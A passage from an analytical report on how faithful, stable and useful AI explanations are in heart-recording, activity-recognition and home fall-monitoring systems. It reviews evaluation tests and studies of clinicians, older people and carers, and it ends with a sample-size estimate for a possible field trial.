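PGI stands for "prediction gap on important features", and x′ is a copy of the input x with those features altered. Altering all the other features instead gives PGU, the gap on unimportant features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Both numbers are hard to interpret alone, so researchers also compute them for random importance scores, which any explanation method should beat.

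An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), showed how badly explanation methods can perform on data that resemble sensor recordings. The researchers generated 70 artificial data sets, each with 50 signals over 50 time steps. They placed the informative values in the data, so they knew which values a good explanation should identify. They applied ten explanation methods to several kinds of network and reported results for networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

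The methods often identified the right moment but not the right signal, because a method that scored one signal highly at some time step tended to score nearly all the others highly too. For the 03:10 alert, such an explanation would identify the right minute but score the front-door signal as highly as the wrist signal. For LSTM networks, the type that Das and colleagues used in the Milan home, deleting the top-scoring inputs reduced accuracy about as much as deleting random ones.

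Ismail and colleagues also found a partial remedy that substantially improved the maps. Their procedure first masks each whole time step and records how much the explanation changes. It then masks single signals within only the time steps that mattered, and multiplies the two results.

The benchmark also cast doubt on the deletion test, because the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy were usually the worst at finding the informative values. Ismail and colleagues could replace deleted values with new ones from the process that generated the data. Nobody can do that with a real resident's data, so a program has to fill the gap with a flat line, an average or noise. The output may then fall because the input is unlike anything in the training data, even if the deleted values were unimportant.

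A network may also use only a few of the many informative values in its input. An explanation that identified exactly those few would be faithful, but it would score lower on the benchmark for omitting the rest.

### Changing the input slightly

Stability tests make a small change to the input and compare the explanations before and after. If e is the explanation, one common measure is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \rVert}{\lVert (x - x')/x \rVert}$$

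where x′ ranges over slightly altered inputs for which the prediction stays the same. The measure divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, so zero is ideal and a high value means instability.

In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) applied these tests to recordings of 40 people doing 60 activities. A depth camera had tracked their joints, and a network classified the activities from the resulting stick figures. The researchers shifted joints by 2.5 cm, which is within the camera's usual error, and kept each shift constant throughout a recording so that the movement still looked natural. They tested Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM and random scores on jumping up, the activity the network recognised best, and writing, the one it recognised worst.

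The group then repeated the tests on a medical model in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2024). The model predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants' movements by taking the median output of 70 networks. The group also tested ten of those networks separately. Numbers in the table are comparable only within a row.

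| Data | PGI: Grad-CAM / random (higher is better) | PGU: Grad-CAM / random (lower is better) | Instability: Grad-CAM / random (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.08 / 2.19 | 1.51 / 1.83 | 174 / 1,228 |
| Jumping up | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 39 / 1,233 |
| Infants, all 70 networks | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 39 / 146 |
| Infants, network 10 alone | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 54 / 161 |

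For the action "jumping up", the output barely changed no matter which joints the researchers moved, so the deletion test could not distinguish Grad-CAM from random scores. For "writing", random scores did slightly better on PGI. Pellano and colleagues concluded that the faithfulness test is unreliable for this network and that stability is more dependable. Kundu and colleagues draw much the same lesson from the study in their review.

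That lesson is doubtful. Random scores are a very weak baseline for a stability test because they change completely from one run to the next. A tool that highlighted the right hand in every recording would be perfectly stable without explaining anything. The poor PGI results may also mean that Grad-CAM picked out the wrong joints and the test correctly detected this.

On the infant data, Grad-CAM did better than random scores on all three measures for the combined model, though only slightly on PGI. For network 10, with the same method and the same infants, it did worse than random scores on both faithfulness measures. A good result therefore applies only to the network tested, and a supplier that retrains its detector would have to repeat the test, which took about an hour of computing for each five-second clip of infant data. The tests also covered only clips that the model had classified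 correctly, so they provide no evidence about explanations of its mistakes.

### Randomising the weights

In another test, researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and recompute the explanation after each step. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned, and probably just follows the shape of the signal. Some explanation methods fail this test on photographs.

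Arends and colleagues ran the randomisation test on a network that detects atrial fibrillation. The maps from all 12 attribution methods lost most of their resemblance to the originals within three steps, about as fast as the network lost its accuracy. Three methods based on plain gradients or close variants still produced maps with some resemblance to the originals after the researchers had randomised every layer. One of the three was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

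Passing this test is a low bar, because a map can depend on the weights and still put the emphasis in the wrong place.

The same researchers also checked whether retraining changes the explanations. For each heart finding, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared their maps for the same recording. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65, where 1 would mean identical maps. Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM, had the lowest at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest at 0.82. Some of SmoothGrad's consistency may not come from what the networks learned, since part of its map remains even when the network has learned nothing.

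Low consistency is also ambiguous, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of a heartbeat, in which case faithful maps should differ. Still, a routine software update could change the explanation an operator sees for an identical alert.

### Stable and wrong

A study of heart recordings from November 2026 shows how far stability and faithfulness can diverge. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained a network to detect a dangerous delay in the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. The network classified images of single heartbeats, in which colour showed how close the delay was to a danger threshold. The researchers then applied eight explanation methods to 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people with epilepsy. These are the median results for five of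 the methods:

| Method | Stability (1 is ideal) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.006 | 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.739 | 0.628 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.921 | 0.620 |
| Occlusion | 0.999 | 0.818 |

Grad-CAM produced an almost identical map every time, but altering the regions it marked as important barely changed the predicted risk. Hutchinson and colleagues think the map is too coarse for a thin line on a page. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the output among the inputs, gave reasonably faithful scores, but they changed almost completely when the input changed slightly.

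Occlusion did best on both measures. But it computes its scores by covering parts of the input and recording the change in the output. The faithfulness test works in a similar way, which partly explains occlusion's high score on it. The same caution applies to a study by Tempel and colleagues that Kundu and colleagues describe. It confirmed SHAP scores for body joints by altering the joints and observing the output, but SHAP also works by replacing inputs.

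Faithfulness also depended heavily on whether the network had detected the problem. For one method, median faithfulness was 0.698 for at-risk heartbeats that the network flagged and −0.092 for those it missed. Across methods, faithfulness rose with the predicted risk, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, probably because altering the inputs cannot do much to lower a risk score that is already near zero.

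Explanations initially seemed far more faithful for the coloured images than for black-and-white versions of the same heartbeats. But the black-and-white network had flagged only 23 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats, compared with 85 for the colour network. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 20 heartbeats that both networks had classified correctly. A council that compared two suppliers' faithfulness scores could likewise reward the detector that raises more alarms. The deletion test also has very little to measure for a missed fall, where a family may most want an explanation.

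### Different answers about the same prediction

Cardiologists know which part of a heartbeat to inspect for certain conditions. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge in *Beyond Local Inspection* to compare 13 attribution methods on four networks, each trained to detect one heart condition. For myocardial ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, the main evidence is in the ST segment, a low stretch of the trace between two tall waves. On the same network and recordings, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation placed 4.6% of its relevance there and another placed 63.8%, compared with 38.1% for random scores.

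Each version may be correct by its own definition of relevance, but a cardiologist who wants to know whether the network used the ST segment would get opposite answers from the two.

Much of the difference comes from one step in the calculation. The version with 4.6% ties relevance to the height of the signal, so tall waves get high scores. The other version uses only the signal's sign, so it does not penalize low stretches. Integrated gradients has the same weakness as the 4.6% version, with an average correlation of 0.69 between its scores and the height of the signal. It placed 96.2% of its relevance in the right region for a condition that shows in the tall waves, but only 28.1% for one that shows in a low stretch, compared with 34.0% for random scores.

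A supplier that checked integrated gradients only on the tall-wave condition would have thought it excellent. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one of the four conditions. Explanations of fall detectors could have a similar problem, because the jolt of a fall produces a tall peak in the signal and the stillness afterwards is nearly flat.

Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. A network might have used something else instead of the ST segment, in which case 63.8% would be the misleading figure. They left out methods that alter the input because altered heartbeats may not resemble real ones.

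Arends and colleagues obtained very different maps from unrelated methods. Closely related methods agreed much better, with a correlation of up to 0.96. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since they may share most of a formula.

### Two sensors that record the same event

Methods can also give a misleading picture when two sensors record the same thing, as often happens in homes. Suppose the 03:10 system has a hall sensor instead of the front-door sensor. The hall sensor always fires together with the bathroom sensor, and the model accepts either of them as evidence. The alarm score is 0.10 with no evidence, 0.30 with the bathroom, the hall or both, 0.40 with the wrist alone, and 0.90 with the wrist and at least one of the other two. There are now six orders in which the sensors can join:

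| Order of joining | Bathroom adds | Hall adds | Wrist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, hall, wrist | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bathroom, wrist, hall | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Hall, bathroom, wrist | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Hall, wrist, bathroom | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wrist, bathroom, hall | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrist, hall, bathroom | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | **0.15** | **0.15** | **0.50** |

The woman's night and the alarm score of 0.90 are unchanged, but the bathroom's Shapley value has fallen from 0.35 to 0.15, and the wrist's has risen from 0.45 to 0.50. An operator who sees these values would probably conclude that the jolt mostly caused the alert, and might not think of the stomach bug in the woman's file.

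The deletion test is even more misleading here. Removing only the bathroom signal leaves the score at 0.90 because the hall signal is still there, so the bathroom signal appears not to matter. Removing both signals lowers the score to 0.40.

The supplier can fix this by treating the two sensors as one input called "bathroom visit", which returns the Shapley values to 0.35 and 0.45. But the supplier has to notice that the sensors fire together, and many sensors overlap only partly. Wearable signals have the same problem. In work reviewed by Kundu and colleagues, Bijalwan and colleagues reported that correlated movement signals can make LIME's explanations vary from case to case.

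Now compare this model with one that reads only the bathroom sensor and ignores the hall. The two models give the same output on every real night, because the sensors always fire together. What SHAP reports for the bathroom-only model depends on how the program fills in missing signals:

- If it draws them independently, the hall gets 0, which is true of the model. To get this answer, however, the program has to run the model on nights when only one of the two sensors fires, and such nights never occur.
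- If it draws them from nights that match the known signals, the hall gets 0.15, although the model never reads that sensor. Once the program knows that the hall sensor fired, it infers that the bathroom sensor fired too.

The difference between the models matters when the bathroom sensor's battery runs out. The model that accepts either sensor would still score the 03:10 events at 0.90, but the bathroom-only model would score them at 0.40, too low for an alarm.

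### Why a language model can explain a mistake so well

When a large language model (LLM) turns attribution scores into prose, the scores may already misrepresent the classifier, and the LLM may add claims that the scores do not support. In the LLMExplainer system of Fiori and colleagues, the LLM receives only the label and the main sensor states. But it has learned from text which objects, places and activities go together, so it can nearly always find some connection between the label and those states.

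In one test, a person was preparing a hot meal, but the classifier predicted "taking medicines", with the living-room couch and the television as its main evidence. LLMExplainer wrote that a television "often indicates a relaxed environment where someone might take their medicines". The same evidence would have supported "watching television" far better. Fiori and colleagues note that many errors occur while people move from one activity to another. The classifier must still assign a label from its list, and the LLM then has to justify a label that fits the evidence badly.

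A supplier could check for this by giving the LLM the same sensor states with a wrong label. If the LLM writes an equally convincing paragraph, its explanations cannot help a carer judge whether a label is right. Like weight randomisation, this check shows whether the explanation depends on what it is supposed to explain.

A deletion test can also check written explanations. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) describes one for a system that classifies heartbeats and explains its decisions in words. For 160 heartbeats, the test disrupts the feature cited in the explanation, such as the small P wave or the regularity of the rhythm. It then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss after a similar change to an unrelated part of the signal. An explanation that cited a pill bottle would fail without being tested, because there is no pill-bottle signal to disrupt.

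The problem remains when the LLM itself chooses the activity, because its explanation is still generated text, not a record of the computation that produced the label.

### Should validation replace explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that weaknesses like these make explanations of single cases too unreliable to justify a decision about a particular patient. Even when a heat map marks the right place, doctors tend to assume that the model found what they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that current methods can give a rough idea of how a model behaves across many cases. But they conclude that health services should rely on thorough validation, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and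 that regulators should be wary of making explainability a condition of use.

Most of the later evidence supports them. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* cites a systematic review of 45 studies, which found that explanation methods for heart recordings had not been validated enough for deployment. For activity recognition, Kundu and colleagues report that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations. Researchers use different tests, and many still only inspect examples by eye, so it is hard to compare methods or rely on claims that a model is interpretable.

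Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) state in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* that AI models for heart recordings are the only type of AI shown to reduce deaths in a randomised trial. This is the kind of evidence London asked for, and it suggests that validation can do what Ghassemi and colleagues ask of it.

The point about single cases is the hardest to answer, because nearly all the test results above are averages or medians over many recordings. If a tool's explanations are faithful nine times out of ten, the operator at 03:10 still does not know whether the one she is looking at is faithful.

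Developers and auditors are in a better position than operators, and Ghassemi and colleagues themselves see a use for explanations in development and auditing. Patlatzoglou and colleagues list detecting weaknesses and biases among the reasons for explaining a model. A developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. For example, LIME gave time a high score in the study by Bijalwan and colleagues, so a developer could record the activities in a different order and check whether accuracy falls. A false lead wastes some of her time, whereas an operator has to act within minutes. But auditors cannot assume that errors cancel out over many cases. The bias towards tall waves that Gumpfer and colleagues found was systematic, so more heartbeats would not have removed it.

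Another reply, which also applies to London, is that people cannot judge a single output from an error rate. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds all current approaches somewhat unsatisfactory, but argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it better. Validation is also largely missing in assisted living, especially for people with advanced dementia, so a care home that gave up on explanations today would often have neither explanations nor validation.

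Interpretable models avoid the problem of faithfulness but are sometimes less accurate. Patlatzoglou and colleagues compressed each heartbeat into a few dozen features, each corresponding to a visible change in the shape of the trace. A weighted sum of these features, which a doctor can follow, estimated patients' ages with an average error of 10.1 years, compared with 8.5 years for a neural network that used the same features. For predicting death within five years, the weighted sum scored 0.77 and the network 0.81, while guessing would score 0.5.

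When an opaque detector raises an alert, the supplier can still rerun it without part of the evidence and report the result: "Without the movement in the bathroom and hall, the score would have been 0.40, which is too low for an alarm." This is more modest than an account of the model's reasons, but it is true however the model works internally, as long as the supplier also states what replaced the missing signals. An operator who wants to disregard the bathroom visit also needs this score.

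## Whether explanations help residents, carers and clinicians

Even if the 03:10 alert would have scored 0.40 without the bathroom and hall signals, knowing this may not improve the operator's decision. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to measure what people do after reading them, but many studies only ask participants how satisfied they are or how much they trust the system.

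### Liking, understanding, trust and reliance

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- A person likes an explanation if she finds it clear or satisfying.
- She understands the system if she can tell what it based an output on and predict how it would respond to other events.
- She trusts it if she believes it will help her when she is unsure and has something to lose.
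- She relies on it appropriately if she follows it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) stress the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. In their scheme, people over-rely on a model if they follow it when their own judgement was better, and under-rely on it if they ignore it when the model was better.

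Suppose the dashboard adds a line to the 03:10 alert: "Main causes: 50 minutes of movement in the bathroom and a jolt at the wrist." The operator likes it, can repeat it to the daughter and feels more confident in the system, and a questionnaire would record all of these as improvements. But if the woman only knocked her hand on the basin, the operator may now send a responder straight away instead of telephoning a second time.

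Now imagine 100 such alerts in a service where the operator decides whether to send someone. In each case the resident has not answered the first call, and in 20 cases she has fallen. The numbers below are invented:

| | Responders sent to 20 real falls | Responders sent to 80 false alarms | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 16 | 24 | 16 + 56 = **72** |
| Alert and explanation | 18 | 40 | 18 + 40 = **58** |

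The operator makes fewer correct decisions with the explanation because she believes more false alarms. But two more people who fell get help, and a care provider might well accept 16 needless visits for that. A single figure for appropriate reliance does not show this trade-off, so a study should report missed falls and needless visits separately.

The explanation could also make her rely on the system too little. She might read "bathroom", remember the stomach bug in the woman's file and decide to wait, when the woman may be lying on the floor. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that under-reliance, like over-reliance, can harm patients.

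Persuasive explanations can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox".

### Experiments on clinicians' decisions

A well-known experiment on this problem appeared in JAMA in 2023. University of Michigan researchers gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

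Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With AI, their accuracy was as follows:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explanations restored only about two of them. Even that gain may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study doesn't rule out a useful effect, but it gives regulators little reason to treat explanations as protection against a faulty model. First author Sarah Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

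Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype model, whose explanations compare the new image with earlier ones. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with its explanation too. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. With only ten participants, that further drop could easily be due to chance.

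Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates when they saw explanations, but their trust in the model did not rise. They relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is no clear difference. Reactions varied widely between participants, with one person's agreement with the model rising from 49% to 98% and another's falling from 97% to 69%.

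When participants in this group had explanations, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it. A care provider that considers only over-reliance could miss this problem.

A larger test on brain scans gave a similar result. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The predictions helped, but the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant.

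#### What the reviews add

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

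The results for trust were just as mixed. Explanations raised trust or related attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Jackson and colleagues summarise this as an increase in trust, which overstates their counts. They also note that some of the decreases were desirable, because clinicians lost trust after seeing explanations of wrong advice. A supplier that reports "higher trust" as a success should therefore also report how often its system was right.

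Explanations sometimes work as intended. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that varied whether the AI's advice was correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice than those who did not. But the experiment was one of three studies in the review that reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Both conditions can arise in monitoring, since operators at night are often short of time and a fluent sentence from a language model can be very reassuring.

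The type of explanation may also matter. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that favoured local explanations, which cover a particular case, over global ones, which describe the whole model. In one study, local explanations improved performance. In the other, they increased agreement with the advice, which helps only if the advice is right. Two further studies found no difference in performance between local methods. This weak evidence suggests that suppliers should worry less about choosing between SHAP and LIME than about whether operators can use the explanations.

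#### From diagnosis to monitoring

These experiments are an imperfect guide to home monitoring. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 concerned diagnosis, only three included nurses and only two took place in real clinical settings. Doctors who read a scan can form their own opinion of it, but a telecare operator usually has no picture of the resident, so she may depend more on the explanation. Unlike most participants in these studies, she can also telephone the patient.

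Hospital alerts are a closer comparison. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which 180 nurses and 107 other treating clinicians assessed 362 alerts. Thirty per cent of the nurses and 9% of the others said an alert had led them to change the patient's care. These figures do not isolate the effect of explanations, but they suggest that an explanation can do little for someone who would not change anything in response to the alert.

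HIV clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* needed to know why the system had flagged a patient as high-risk before deciding whether to act, but they did not look for an explanation every time. A dashboard could therefore show a short reason and leave the details one click away.

### What older people and carers ask for

Studies of smart-home explanations, including those by Das and colleagues and the Milan group, drew many of their participants from online workers much younger than the residents of monitored homes. These participants' preferences are poor evidence of what an 82-year-old resident or a night carer needs.

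Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) did speak to older people for *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*. Their 23 participants were aged 65 to 78. Twelve had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia, and the other 11 were their partners. They looked at storyboards in which a household robot explained a routine reminder or an emergency alert in four ways. For smoke in the kitchen, for example, it could cite:

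- an earlier conversation in which the person had admitted leaving the stove on
- the smoke detector and the temperature in the kitchen
- the fact that the person had gone to the laundry room while food was cooking
- its 95% confidence that there was smoke

In emergencies, explanations based on sensor readings received the largest share of positive ratings. For routine reminders, participants preferred references to earlier conversations, which they found warm and familiar. Confidence scores came last in both situations. One woman who read that the robot was "92% confident" wanted to know what this was based on. A calibrated score may help an operator rank alerts, but it is unlikely to satisfy a resident who asks why the system called them.

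Participants wanted short, direct explanations in an emergency and the chance to ask for more afterwards. One man asked what would happen if his watch gave a false heart rate, as it often did when he sweated. One suggestion was that the robot could tell him the watch had been wrong before and ask how he felt. This is better than citing only the heart rate, because it gives him a reason to doubt the alert and a way to correct it.

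Explanations can also embarrass people or expose their private lives. One woman said her husband, who had once forgotten to switch off the stove, might feel worse if the robot kept warning him too politely. Some couples liked the idea that explanations could be "windows" into each other's routines, but a resident may not want her daughter to receive a message about how long she spent in the bathroom.

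The participants only imagined these situations, and each couple discussed one reminder and one emergency. Nobody had to decide whether an alert was true. The study therefore gives evidence of what people like, and some of what they find understandable, but none of whether they would rely on the system appropriately.

#### The same facts in warmer words

In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) ran a larger experiment with 140 older adults (mean age 66) from an online panel. Most had experience with voice assistants. Each participant followed 16 illustrated scenes in which an assistant called Robin gave an older man a reminder or an alert and explained it by citing either earlier conversations or current sensor data.

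In emergencies, participants reported slightly higher satisfaction and reliance when explanations cited sensor data than when they cited past conversations (by 0.39 and 0.36 points, respectively, on five-point scales). For routine reminders, the source made no clear difference. The emergency result matches the preferences of the 23 people in the earlier study, but for routine reminders those people had preferred explanations that cited past conversations.

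The researchers also varied Robin's manner while keeping the facts the same. For example, an agreeable Robin said that a reminder "might be helpful", while a blunt one ordered the man to take the rubbish out now. The agreeable version scored higher on six of seven measures, including satisfaction, trust and self-reported reliance, but participants did not think it was more intelligent.

The alert was just as likely to be right in either wording, so any extra reliance came only from the tone. There was no neutral version, so warmth may have raised the ratings or rudeness may have lowered them. Several participants called the blunt Robin rude or condescending, and rudeness could make a resident ignore a correct alert. But a warm tone could also make a wrong alert harder to question. In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept this objection to their own work on empathic medical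 software and acknowledge that they did not measure appropriate reliance. A supplier that makes its messages friendlier should also test them on false alarms.

#### People with dementia and those who care for them

Findings about people with mild cognitive impairment apply only partly to people with dementia. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* points out that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret a system's outputs and act on them. The carer then becomes the main recipient of the explanation, even though the resident lives with the consequences.

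Family carers differ in how much detail they want. In *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, one carer wanted to be able to see where information came from but added, "don't put it in my face". Another said that in a sudden crisis she would want help first and look into the sources later. Family carers interviewed for *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* welcomed alerts about changes in relatives with dementia, but two insisted that a human professional check the AI's judgement, so an explanation alone would not be enough for them.

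These groups are small, and researchers are still gathering the wider evidence. *Family and informal caregivers' acceptance, concerns and expectations* describes a planned review of interviews with family carers about AI in dementia care and has no results yet. The experiments above include hardly any paid home carers or telecare operators, although they handle many of the alerts.

### Different explanations for different people

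A resident first needs to know what the sensors record and who sees the data. An installer can tell her this before any alert. After an alert, she may want to know why a stranger is in her bathroom. The responder could say, "Your sensor recorded a jolt, you had been in here for 50 minutes, and you didn't answer the phone." Part of that reason comes from the operator's decision, which no explanation of the model would include. The preference for sensor facts in emergencies supports explaining it this way, but someone with dementia may need to hear the explanation several times, and there is no good evidence yet on how to word it for her.

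The carer on duty at night has to decide whether to act or wait. One line giving the sensor, the duration and any evidence against a fall, such as footsteps after the jolt, could help her. If she has a reason to discount the bathroom visit, she also needs to see the score without it. The dashboard should probably not tell her what to do. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information. More agreement would help when the alert is right but do harm when it is wrong. Some of the older people in the 2025 interviews wanted such instructions in an emergency, so the wording people prefer may not lead to the best decisions.

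A doctor who reviews six months of data has more time and a different task, which is to judge whether the patient has changed and how good the evidence is. A chart comparing the patient's walking speed or night-time bathroom visits with earlier values would suit the doctor better than a list of attribution scores for one night. The chart should mark gaps in the data and events such as a new medicine or a visitor. *Remindful* (2026), which concerns reminder systems in dementia care, warns against treating reminder data as "a clean behavioral record". If a patient doesn't confirm a reminder to take a tablet, for instance, she may have forgotten the tablet or taken it without confirming.

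There is little evidence on which explanation format doctors use best. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff compared a SHAP diagram, a table of counterfactuals and an Anchors rule, but they saw only one example of each. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactuals scored higher than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and the experiment did not measure how much they relied on correct and incorrect outputs.

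An auditor investigating a missed fall needs records more than a well-written explanation. The records should include the data and model details needed for traceability, the explanation on the operator's screen, her decision and what actually happened to the resident. With these, the auditor could fill in the table of 100 alerts with real numbers and see whether operators send too many responders or too few. The records are worth keeping regardless of the results of user studies, because nobody can reconstruct the decision without these records.

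### Products and field trials

Some products tell patients what will happen next without explaining the alert. Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in the US state of Georgia, uses a sensor that measures distance with light and detects movements that often come before a patient gets out of bed. According to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026), the device tells the patient that "help is on the way" and alerts the staff. The supplier's founder estimates that it can give 30 to 60 seconds' notice for some patients. A nurse would have almost no time to study an explanation in that period, and may not need one if the only task is to go to the room.

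Emory extended the system to five more hospitals after the pilot unit recorded fewer falls and injuries. The hospital also changed how staff worked with the alerts, so its report does not show how much of the improvement came from the sensor and how much from the new workflow. The report includes no test of whether explanations would have improved the result.

Sutton's home monitoring is closer to the 03:10 case, and its supplier can identify which sensor an anomaly came from. The council's public figures do not show whether this information helps operators make better decisions.

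*Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence* (Piau, Lepage and colleagues, 2019) describes a French trial plan that shows how researchers could study whether explanations help in people's homes. The plan was to follow 25 frail or disabled people aged 75 and over who lived alone, with motion sensors in four rooms and a contact sensor on the front door. Alerts went to a telecare worker. After each automatic alert, a researcher would ask the resident, the family carer and the telecare worker whether it had been relevant. The plan did not compare alerts with and without explanations, but researchers could add that comparison without depriving anyone of an alert.

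Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose operators make the right decision on 70% of alerts and explanations raise this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

alerts in each group. A service with a dozen alerts a day, like the one in Luyang, would take about seven months to collect 2,500. The trial would need even more if a few operators handled most of the alerts, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

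The trial could show whether explanations reduce needless visits, but it would include few real falls. If only 1 in 289 alerts is real, as in the earlier calculation, 2,500 alerts would include about nine falls. Researchers could add simulated night shifts in which operators respond to recordings of real falls mixed with false alarms, with and without explanations. Aderinola and colleagues used recordings of 150 real falls to test their models, and operators could judge similar recordings without putting anyone at risk.
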